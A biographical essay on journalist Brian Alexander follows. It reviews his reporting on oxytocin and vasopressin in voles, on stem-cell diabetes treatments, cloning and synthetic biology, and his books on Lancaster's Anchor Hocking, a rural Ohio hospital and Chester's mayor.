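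- **Vasopressin in males.** After mating, a male prairie vole prefers his partner and attacks strangers. James Winslow and colleagues (1993) found that a drug blocking vasopressin's receptor before mating prevented both changes. Males that received vasopressin showed both without having mated.

All these voles make both hormones, so the hormones alone could not explain why only one species pairs up. The difference was that prairie voles have many receptors for them in brain areas that deal with reward, where the other two species have few. To test whether this mattered, Miranda Lim, Young and colleagues (2004) used a harmless virus to carry extra copies of the vasopressin receptor gene into one of those areas, the ventral pallidum, in male meadow voles. The treated males then huddled with their partners much more than untreated males did. Young proposed that sex releases the hormones while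 the animal is smelling its partner, and the reward system then links the pleasure to that partner.

In *The Chemistry Between Us* (2012), Young and Alexander applied this to people, arguing that human desire, love and fidelity depend on circuits like the voles'. In their account, a woman's attachment to a man uses the circuits that bind a mother to her baby, and a man's attachment to a woman uses the circuits that a male animal uses to defend territory. *New Scientist*, *Publishers Weekly* and *Kirkus Reviews* gave the book good reviews.

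The evidence in people was much thinner than the evidence in voles. Researchers cannot inject viruses into people's brains to test the effect on bonding, so they looked for natural genetic differences. Hasse Walum and colleagues (2008) studied Swedish twins and their partners, and found that one variant near the vasopressin receptor gene was associated with weaker bonds in men. Among men with two copies, 34 per cent reported a marital crisis in the past year, against 15 per cent of men with none. But the variant explained little of the variation among men. The genetics were complicated even in voles. Young's laboratory had linked pair bonding to a stretch of repeated DNA near the same gene, but Sabine Fink and colleagues (2006) later found similar stretches in many species that do not form pairs.

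Other researchers had volunteers inhale oxytocin through a nasal spray and reported that it made them more trusting. Much of the popular science about the "love hormone" relied on studies of this kind. In 2016 Young, Walum and Irwin Waldman calculated that the typical spray study had far too few participants to detect a realistic effect, and concluded that most published positive findings were probably false.

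More surprisingly, when Kristen Berendzen and colleagues (2023) used gene editing to breed prairie voles with no working oxytocin receptors, the animals still formed pair bonds. The females also gave birth and nursed, though fewer of their pups survived to weaning. This does not overturn the earlier experiments, because an animal that grows up without the receptor may come to rely on other signals, whereas an adult given a blocking drug has no time to adjust. Still, oxytocin now looks like one of several things that sustain a bond, which casts some doubt on any theory of human love that relies heavily on it. Young died in March 2024, aged 56.

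In *Rapture*, Alexander had observed and teased people who expected biology to answer the largest human questions, but in this book he argued for a biological answer to one of them himself. As a co-author, he had to help his partner make the case, which is hard to do while also checking it.

### Back to biotechnology

Alexander went back to reporting in the articles he wrote for *MIT Technology Review* between 2015 and 2017. The first, "A Pancreas in a Capsule", returned to embryonic stem cells and their possible use against type 1 diabetes, in which the immune system destroys the beta cells that sense blood sugar and release insulin. He recalled the "stem-cell wars" of the Bush years, when parents of children with the disease campaigned for the research. In the article's opening, reprinted in BioSpace's *A Pancreas In A Capsule*, Alexander wrote that scientists had told the parents embryonic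 cells "would lead to amazing cures", and that the parents "spent millions on TV ads, lobbying, and countless phone calls to Congress".

Fourteen years later, three patients had received a treatment from ViaCyte, a small San Diego company. It had grown immature pancreas cells from embryonic stem cells and sealed them in pouches to be placed under the skin, where they were supposed to mature. ViaCyte's chief scientist, Kevin D'Amour, told Alexander that everyone had once thought of cell replacement as low-hanging fruit, "but it turned out to be a coconut, not an apple". California Stem Cell Report's *ViaCyte's hESC Diabetes Effort Examined, Critiqued in MIT Publication* (2015) quoted Alexander's article at length and noted that California had put $55 million into the company.

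Alexander wrote at length about the doubts of a rival, Douglas Melton, a Harvard biologist with two diabetic children. Melton expected scar tissue to grow over the capsules and starve the cells of oxygen. He also thought many of the cells would turn into the wrong type, so a patient would need a device "about the size of a DVD player". ViaCyte said eight capsules would be enough, each holding less than the volume of one M&M. Melton's competing method was to grow fully mature beta cells in the laboratory first.

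Melton was right about the scar tissue, which caused problems for ViaCyte's early capsules. Vertex Pharmaceuticals, which bought ViaCyte in 2022, had more success with cells based on Melton's method. Vertex infuses the cells without a capsule, through the vein that feeds the liver, and patients take drugs to stop the immune system from attacking them. A year after one infusion, 10 of 12 people with severe type 1 diabetes no longer needed insulin, according to a 2025 *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *People with Severe Type 1 Diabetes are Cured in Small Trial*. The parents' hope was therefore reasonable, but their children had grown up before anyone could show it.

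A month after the diabetes article, Alexander returned to the subject of his *Wired* cover story. The case for human cloning had since collapsed. In 2004 and 2005 the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo Suk reported obtaining stem cells from cloned human embryos, but by the end of 2005 his work had been exposed as a fraud. Panos Zavos, the fertility specialist who had promised a cloned baby, was still talking about his efforts in 2008, but "people stopped listening", according to STAT's *Cloning humans is technically possible. Its curious no one has tried* (2020).

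In MIT Technology Review's *Is Cloning Still a Viable Technology?* (2015), Alexander described a small, isolated field. Shoukhrat Mitalipov, whose laboratory had obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, called the technique "a pure science project". Drug companies had no interest in it. Australia had one commercial cloning unit left, down from at least seven around the time of Dolly's birth. In New Orleans, Martha Gomez had cloned endangered wild cats, but her caracal kittens died after two months.

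Alexander concluded that cloning had found "its real value as a research tool" after "we got over the fantasy of making copies of people". He did not mention that he had once written a cover story announcing that someone would clone a human within a year, though the "we" may have been a partial acknowledgment of his own role. He also dismissed the market for cloning too soon. Viagen, which he described as a cloner of cattle, horses and rodeo bulls, went on to sell cloned dogs and cats to bereaved owners, a service that a billionaire featured in *Rapture* had wanted.

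His next article, *Synthetic Life Seeks Work*, appeared in MIT Technology Review in 2015. It was about the chemist Floyd Romesberg, who had added two artificial letters, X and Y, to the four in a bacterium's DNA. Cells read DNA in groups of three letters, and each group can specify an amino acid, the building block of proteins. Four letters allow 64 groups and six allow 216. If each of the 152 new groups specified a new amino acid, a cell could in theory use 172 amino acids instead of the usual 20, and make drugs that no natural cell can.

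Romesberg's company, Synthorx, had announced its first protein. Alexander pointed out that this fell "a bit short" of the goal, because the company had broken the bacteria open and made the protein in a test tube. As a safety measure, the bacteria were supposed to die without a supply of X and Y, but he reported that a tiny fraction had escaped this control by mutating. The first version of the article mistakenly attributed tuberculosis to a virus.

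In April 2016 Alexander covered the "Wellderly" study in an article headlined "Is There a Fountain of Youth in Our DNA?" Scientists in San Diego had spent eight years collecting and reading the genomes of healthy old people. Scripps Health's *Wellderly Study Suggests Link Between Genes That Protect Against Cognitive Decline* reports that they found more variants than usual that protect against mental decline, and that the results suggested a possible link between a sound mind and freedom from chronic disease. The study examined why some people stay healthy into old age, and offered little on how to live to 150.

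Extravagant hopes for biotechnology return in MIT Technology Review's *Biological Teleporter Could Seed Life Through Galaxy* (2017). It describes a machine at Craig Venter's company, Synthetic Genomics, that could receive a genetic sequence as a digital file and build a flu virus's DNA from it without human help. The company hoped hospitals would use such machines to print treatments during an epidemic. One investor, Juan Enriquez, wanted to send the machines into space to seed life there.

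Alexander reported all this with evident enjoyment but called the machine's usefulness "debatable". Making a small amount of seed virus was only one step towards a vaccine, and manufacturers still had to grow the virus in chicken eggs, which took half a year. The machine's DNA also contained too many errors. David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, told him that if anyone tried to make medicines with it, "the FDA would have a cow".

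These articles are more restrained than the *Wired* cover on cloning, but the change since *Rapture* is smaller. He had already written in 2003 that there was very little evidence for stem cell miracles. By 2015 he had trial patients, cell counts and error rates to report, so he no longer had to judge the promises by the character of the people making them. The magazine's short, technical format probably encouraged this too. He still liked asking absurd questions. Enriquez and Dan Gibson, the machine's inventor, both replied "No comment" when he asked whether Venter meant to reproduce his own genome on another planet.

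## Glass House, The Hospital and The Mayor, 2017–2026

Six months before his article on the biological teleporter, Alexander published *Glass House* (2017), about the decline of Lancaster, the Ohio town where he grew up. He had long since moved to California, but he went back to report the book and made friends in Lancaster's dive bars and in country clubs reduced to selling memberships for $100.

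### Anchor Hocking and its owners

For most of the twentieth century, Lancaster's economy depended on Anchor Hocking, a glass company. At its peak after the Second World War, the company was the world's largest maker of glassware and employed more than 5,000 people in the town, according to Michigan Public's *'Glass House' Chronicles The Sharp Decline Of An All-American Factory Town*, which has highlights from Alexander's *Fresh Air* radio interview. In 1947, *Forbes* devoted almost all of its thirtieth-anniversary issue to Lancaster, presenting it as the model American town.

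Alexander mostly accepts that picture. He compared his childhood there to *Leave It to Beaver*, a television comedy about a contented suburban family, though he acknowledged some poverty, scandal and a fair amount of drinking. His grandfather, a glass worker from western Pennsylvania, used to say he had never seen a town with more churches and more bars.

The company's executives worked downtown, and their wives, who mostly had no careers of their own, ran much of the town's public life. They organised hospital benefits and vaccination drives, and went to council meetings to get the streets paved. This ended in 1987, when Newell, a publicly traded maker of household goods, took over Anchor Hocking, fired the executives and closed the headquarters. The new managers lived in Columbus. Many people in Lancaster are sure Newell told them to live there to keep them out of local charities, but Alexander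 looked for proof and found none.

Workers told Alexander that under Newell the company became more efficient and made money, and that they were not unhappy, although it never again felt like a family firm. Lancaster lost its leading families when Newell, an ordinary manufacturer, took over, seventeen years before a private equity firm owned the company.

Private equity firms buy companies, often with borrowed money that the companies must repay, and later sell them. Suppose a firm buys a factory for $100 million, using $20 million of its own money and borrowing the other $80 million. At 8 per cent, the factory must pay $6.4 million a year in interest. If it used to make $10 million a year, it has $3.6 million left for new furnaces, pay rises and paying off the loan.

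The firm can also take money out before it sells. It may charge the factory a yearly fee for advice. It may have the factory borrow another $20 million and pay it out as a dividend, recovering the firm's whole stake. Or the factory may sell its buildings and rent them back, which raises cash once but adds rent every year. The firm sells at a profit if the factory prospers, but most of the loss falls on lenders, workers and pensioners if it goes bankrupt.

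Private equity firms answer that debt makes managers cut waste, and that they often buy businesses nobody else wants. Both points have some force in Anchor Hocking's case, since one of its buyers took it out of bankruptcy. The main sales after Newell were these:

- In 2004 Newell sold Anchor Hocking and two other housewares businesses to Cerberus Capital Management for $310 million. The group went bankrupt two years later.
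- In 2007 Monomoy Capital Partners bought Anchor Hocking. In 2012 it combined the company with Oneida, which makes cutlery, under the name EveryWare Global.
- In 2013 EveryWare joined the stock market and took out a $250 million loan, part of which replaced older debt. Its existing owners, chiefly Monomoy, received $90 million in cash.
- In 2015 EveryWare went bankrupt, and its lenders took ownership in place of most of what it owed them.

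The 2013 deal most resembles the dividend in the example. Monomoy took out cash while the company carried a loan it could not repay. By spring 2014, EveryWare was so short of money that it stopped production in Lancaster for several weeks.

Craig Calcaterra's admiring review on his own website, *Glass House*, listed the methods used on the company: heavy debt, fees, the sale and leaseback of assets, and broken pension promises. It also counted the investor Carl Icahn among the private equity financiers, but Icahn's part came earlier and involved greenmail, in which an investor buys a block of shares, threatens a takeover, and gets the company to buy the block back at a higher price. By Calcaterra's account, Icahn made several million dollars this way.

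### Wages, drugs and the argument over causes

Alexander calls this "pirate capitalism". In a talk covered by Ohio State University's *Glass House author discusses decline of small towns with students and faculty*, he described investors who buy manufacturers to raid their profits and then resell the companies, and said that a company's owners and its town do not necessarily have the same interests. In his view, the debts led to lower pay and fewer good jobs, and then poverty and drug use rose.

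The first step in that argument is the strongest. Money spent on interest and fees is not available for wages, and Anchor Hocking's workers lost pay, benefits and pensions. But Alexander overstated the result when he told *Fresh Air* that all the jobs in Lancaster paid the minimum wage or less, because Anchor Hocking still ran a unionised plant there.

The link to drugs is harder to establish. Alexander cited a map showing that 58 per cent of the children in the social service system in Fairfield County, which includes Lancaster, had parents who used opiates. In neighbouring Hocking County the figure was over 70 per cent. These figures cover only families already in serious trouble, so they do not show how common drug use was in the county or what caused it.

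Researchers have since tested the connection on a larger scale. Atheendar Venkataramani and colleagues (2020) compared manufacturing counties where a car assembly plant had closed with counties where the plants stayed open. Five years after a closure, opioid deaths were about 85 per cent higher than expected from the trend in the other counties. The economist Christopher Ruhm (2019) studied counties nationwide and found that worsening economic conditions explained less than a tenth of the rise in drug deaths. He put more weight on which drugs were available. Both findings can be right, since the sudden loss of a big plant is worse than a slow decline. Lancaster falls between the two, because it kept its factory but lost much of what the factory used to provide.

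Many economists would also begin with trade. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues (2016) estimated that Chinese competition cost the United States at least two million jobs between 1999 and 2011. Alexander told *Fresh Air* that foreign wages, a third or less of a unionised glass worker's, were "an element, but it's far from the only one". He objected to people who shrug at industrial decline as "like how the dinosaurs died", when politicians, economists and financiers had made deliberate choices. Calcaterra went further than Alexander, arguing that glass is too fragile for its manufacture to move abroad easily.

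The dates partly support Alexander's argument. Newell closed the headquarters well before the surge in Chinese imports, so imports cannot explain the loss of the executives. But Cerberus and Monomoy owned the company during that surge, and it is hard to say how Anchor Hocking would have done with the same competitors and no debt.

Buyouts don't always lead to job losses, either. Steven Davis and colleagues (2019) studied thousands of US buyouts and found that, compared with similar firms, employment over two years fell by 13 per cent when the target was a listed company and rose by 13 per cent when it was privately held. Alexander's account of Anchor Hocking may be right but not a fair picture of private equity in general. Lancaster itself gained from private equity in 2025, when Anchor Hocking, by then owned by a different private equity firm, closed a glass plant in Charleroi, Pennsylvania,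 and moved the work to Lancaster.

### The contrast with Hillbilly Elegy

*Glass House* came out a few months after J. D. Vance's *Hillbilly Elegy* (2016), a best-selling memoir of a family in Middletown, another Ohio factory town. Vance, now vice-president of the United States, blamed drugs and family breakdown largely on a culture in which people had stopped taking responsibility for their lives. Calcaterra called Alexander's book "the anti-'Hillbilly Elegy'". In his view, Vance had no evidence that millions of people had suffered a moral failure at the same time, while Alexander had found causes that anyone could follow step by step. He added that Vance's explanation conveniently excused the kinds of investment firms Vance had worked for.

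Calcaterra makes the two books sound more opposed than they are. Like Vance, Alexander thinks that habits and relationships hold a town together, which is why he spends so much time on the executives' wives. He and Vance differ over what damaged those habits. Alexander can name a takeover and its date, which makes his claim easier to check.

The host of *Book Nook*, a programme on the Ohio radio station WYSO, called *Glass House* one of the most impressive works of non-fiction he had read in 2017. The book won the Ohioana Book Award for non-fiction in 2018, and Ohio State University's *Book Salon* (2021) also mentions a prize from the Books by the Banks festival. Alexander appeared at the Obama Foundation's summit in Chicago in 2017 and at *The Atlantic*'s Heartland Summit in Des Moines in 2018.

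### Robots and the 2016 election

Donald Trump won 61 per cent of the vote in Fairfield County in 2016. On election day a woman in Lancaster told Alexander she had voted for Trump because she wanted "it to be like it was". Alexander thought Trump expressed an anger that people there wished they could express themselves. He expected them to find this empty eventually, but said he couldn't be sure. Trump carried the county again in 2020 and 2024.

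Alexander considered another explanation in "Why robots helped Donald Trump win" (MIT Technology Review, June 2018). He set the article in Toledo, a car-making city in north-western Ohio with an unusually high number of industrial robots per worker.

The headline matches the conclusion of *Political Machinery* (2018), by Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen of Oxford University. They measured each local labour market's exposure to robots by combining the number of robots installed in each industry with that industry's share of local employment. When they compared exposure with the change in each area's vote since 2012, they found that Trump gained more where exposure was higher, even after allowing for trade and offshoring. They calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the election, if exposure had not grown in the years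 just before it.

That last result is less impressive than it sounds, because Trump won the three states by fewer than 80,000 votes in all, and almost anything that moved a few voters could have decided them. Autor and colleagues had already reached the same conclusion about those states using Chinese imports instead of robots. The overall pattern is more solid and fits what Alexander had heard in Lancaster: people who felt that the economy had left them behind were more willing to vote for a break with the past.

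### The Hospital

For his next book, Alexander went to Bryan, a town of about 8,500 people in the opposite corner of Ohio. Bryan makes Dum-Dums lollipops and made the Etch A Sketch drawing toy until production moved to China. Its hospital, part of Community Hospitals and Wellness Centers, was independent, which had become rare. Alexander followed the hospital from March 2018 to August 2020, and St. Martin's Press published *The Hospital* in March 2021.

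Alexander watched the chief executive, Phil Ennen, try to keep the hospital solvent without lowering its standards. This was hard partly because of how American hospitals are paid. Medicare, the federal insurance for older people, sets its own prices. Private insurers pay more, about two and a half times the Medicare rate in 2018, according to Christopher Whaley and colleagues at the RAND Corporation (2020). A hospital in an ageing, low-paid county has fewer privately insured patients, and a small hospital has little power to bargain with their insurers. It must still staff an emergency room all night, however few people come in.

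Ennen's managers tried to solve the problem by expanding. According to Publishers Weekly's *The Hospital* (2020), they wanted to offer more services and attract patients from neighbouring counties, which meant recruiting doctors willing to put up with cold winters and few amenities. They looked abroad, but the Trump administration's immigration policies made that harder. Meanwhile, some of the hospital's doctors were giving patients money for prescriptions so they did not have to wait for payday.

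The patient reviewers remembered was Keith Swihart, a diabetic in his late thirties who had two amputations, three eye operations and a colonoscopy during the book. Years of high blood sugar damage the small blood vessels and nerves. This can cause bleeding at the back of the eye, and it can leave a person unable to feel a cut on the foot, which then becomes infected and will not heal. Doctors can usually prevent or delay these complications with cheap drugs and regular checks, which cost the health system much less than amputating part of a leg.

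*Publishers Weekly* took Swihart's case as an example of the harm caused by a lack of universal health care. Alexander argues more broadly that no insurance plan will fix Americans' health while low pay, insecure work and poverty keep making people ill.

A trial in Oregon gives Alexander some support. In 2008 the state used a lottery to decide which poor adults could apply for Medicaid, a form of public health insurance. Katherine Baicker and colleagues (2013) found that after about two years the winners were more likely to have a diagnosis of diabetes and to take drugs for it, and were less depressed and less burdened by medical bills. Their blood sugar had not clearly improved, but the trial included few diabetics, and two years is short for a disease that does its harm over decades. Sarah Miller and colleagues (2021) later found that expanding Medicaid reduced deaths among poor adults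 in late middle age, so insurance seems to do more than the Oregon trial showed. These findings don't refute Alexander, but they do mean that a patient like Swihart could benefit a good deal from better insurance even while poverty persists.

Alexander also cared about the hospital because of its place in the community. In a passage quoted in a review in Intima, a journal of narrative medicine, he called it "a community glue" as well as an employer and a lifeline. Anchor Hocking had once played that part in Lancaster. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, Ohio ordered hospitals to postpone non-urgent operations, which bring in much of their income.

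Ennen's fight to keep the hospital independent eventually failed. It has since joined Parkview Health, a larger system based in Indiana, and now carries Parkview's name. In 2022, the book won Alexander his second Ohioana award.

### The Mayor

St. Martin's Press published *The Mayor* on 1 December 2026. Its subtitle is *One Poor City's Fight to Bring Back Government and Save the Nation's Soul* (WOSU, 2026). The book is about Chester, Pennsylvania, a majority-Black city on the Delaware River just south of Philadelphia. Chester had about 66,000 people in 1950, when it still had a large shipyard, and has about half as many now. A Republican machine ran it for most of the twentieth century. In November 2022 it filed for bankruptcy, which few American cities have done.

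The main character of *The Mayor* is Stefan Roots, a wastewater plant operator who ran for mayor of Chester in 2023. The publisher's description, in Apple Books' *The Mayor*, describes his aides as a rich businessman and an evangelical graduate student, both white, a former hip-hop promoter, and someone who had sold drugs as a child. It calls them "neophytes". The word fits Roots less well than some of the others, since he was already a councilman and took charge of public safety that year, according to the City of Chester's *Mayor Stefan Roots*. He took office as the city's 33rd mayor on 1 January 2024.

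Alexander blames Chester's condition on a century of political misrule and on what the publisher calls "the deification of market capitalism", and he believes the same forces are now affecting the rest of the country. He gives government more of the blame than he did in *Glass House*, where outsiders harmed Lancaster and the town's own leaders were mostly victims. Local politicians did much of the damage in Chester, but Alexander's remedy is still to improve local government.

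The fate of Chester's hospital closely fits the earlier book. The publisher's description mentions a hospital at risk of closing, and Crozer-Chester Medical Center, just outside the city, closed in May 2025. A private equity firm had for years owned the hospital's parent company, Prospect Medical Holdings. In 2018 Prospect borrowed heavily and paid its shareholders a $457 million dividend, and the next year it sold hospital buildings and rented them back. It went bankrupt in January 2025.

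Early reviews of *The Mayor* are favorable. Kirkus Reviews' *THE MAYOR* sums up the book as "Celebrating a devastated city's slow comeback from poverty, crime, and corruption", and the magazine gave it a starred review. Erik Gunn of *The Progressive* found it "rich with human close-ups". Alexander quotes both on his website, along with about a dozen endorsements from other writers, including Acemoglu, who has since won a Nobel prize. Authors choose such quotations to sell books, and some of the endorsers also appear with Alexander at events. Beth Macy interviewed him at the launch of *The Hospital*, and Andrea Pitzer is due to interview him in Washington in January 2027.

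Reviews have paid too little attention to Alexander's closeness to his subject. Alexander's *Appearances* lists four tour events with Roots, who is still in office and would face the voters again in 2027 if he seeks a second term. A reporter who spends years with a politician and then tours with him will find it hard to be severe. *Kirkus*'s word "celebrating" suggests that Alexander did not aim to be. Chester's accounts and crime figures over the next few years should show whether it has really begun to recover.

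### His reasons for writing about towns

Alexander moved away from science gradually. The day after his article on robots appeared, *MIT Technology Review* published his "The citizen scientist who finds killers from her couch", about a self-taught genealogist who used DNA from distant relatives to identify murder suspects. But all three of his books since 2017 have been about struggling places.

Alexander has said more about why he writes than about why he changed subjects. In *Thoughts on Life and Books* (2026), a newsletter he sent shortly before *The Mayor* appeared, he wrote that he gets to write "about things I care about" and that nothing in his background would have predicted it. He included a chart of income inequality and recalled that prosperity had spread for two generations after the Second World War. "My way of contributing is to write," he added, though he did not expect a book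 to change everything.

Those reasons would apply to stem cells as well as glass factories. Alexander grew up in Lancaster during the post-war prosperity whose loss he regrets, and it seems likely that what happened to the town drew him to the subject more than any disappointment with biotechnology. In the same newsletter, he mentioned that he now had an artificial lens and a piece of pig cartilage in one eye, which he called "bionic", and that he meant to stay defiant while age and death chased him.

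Alexander came closest to stating his motive three weeks later, in *On Tour* (2026). Tee Davis Moses, a Chester woman whose story opens *The Mayor*, had come to one of his events in her best clothes, with her hair piled high. She told him that she had not expected to find herself in such a "big fancy book" and that he was going to make her famous. He wrote that her pride reminded him why he does the work.
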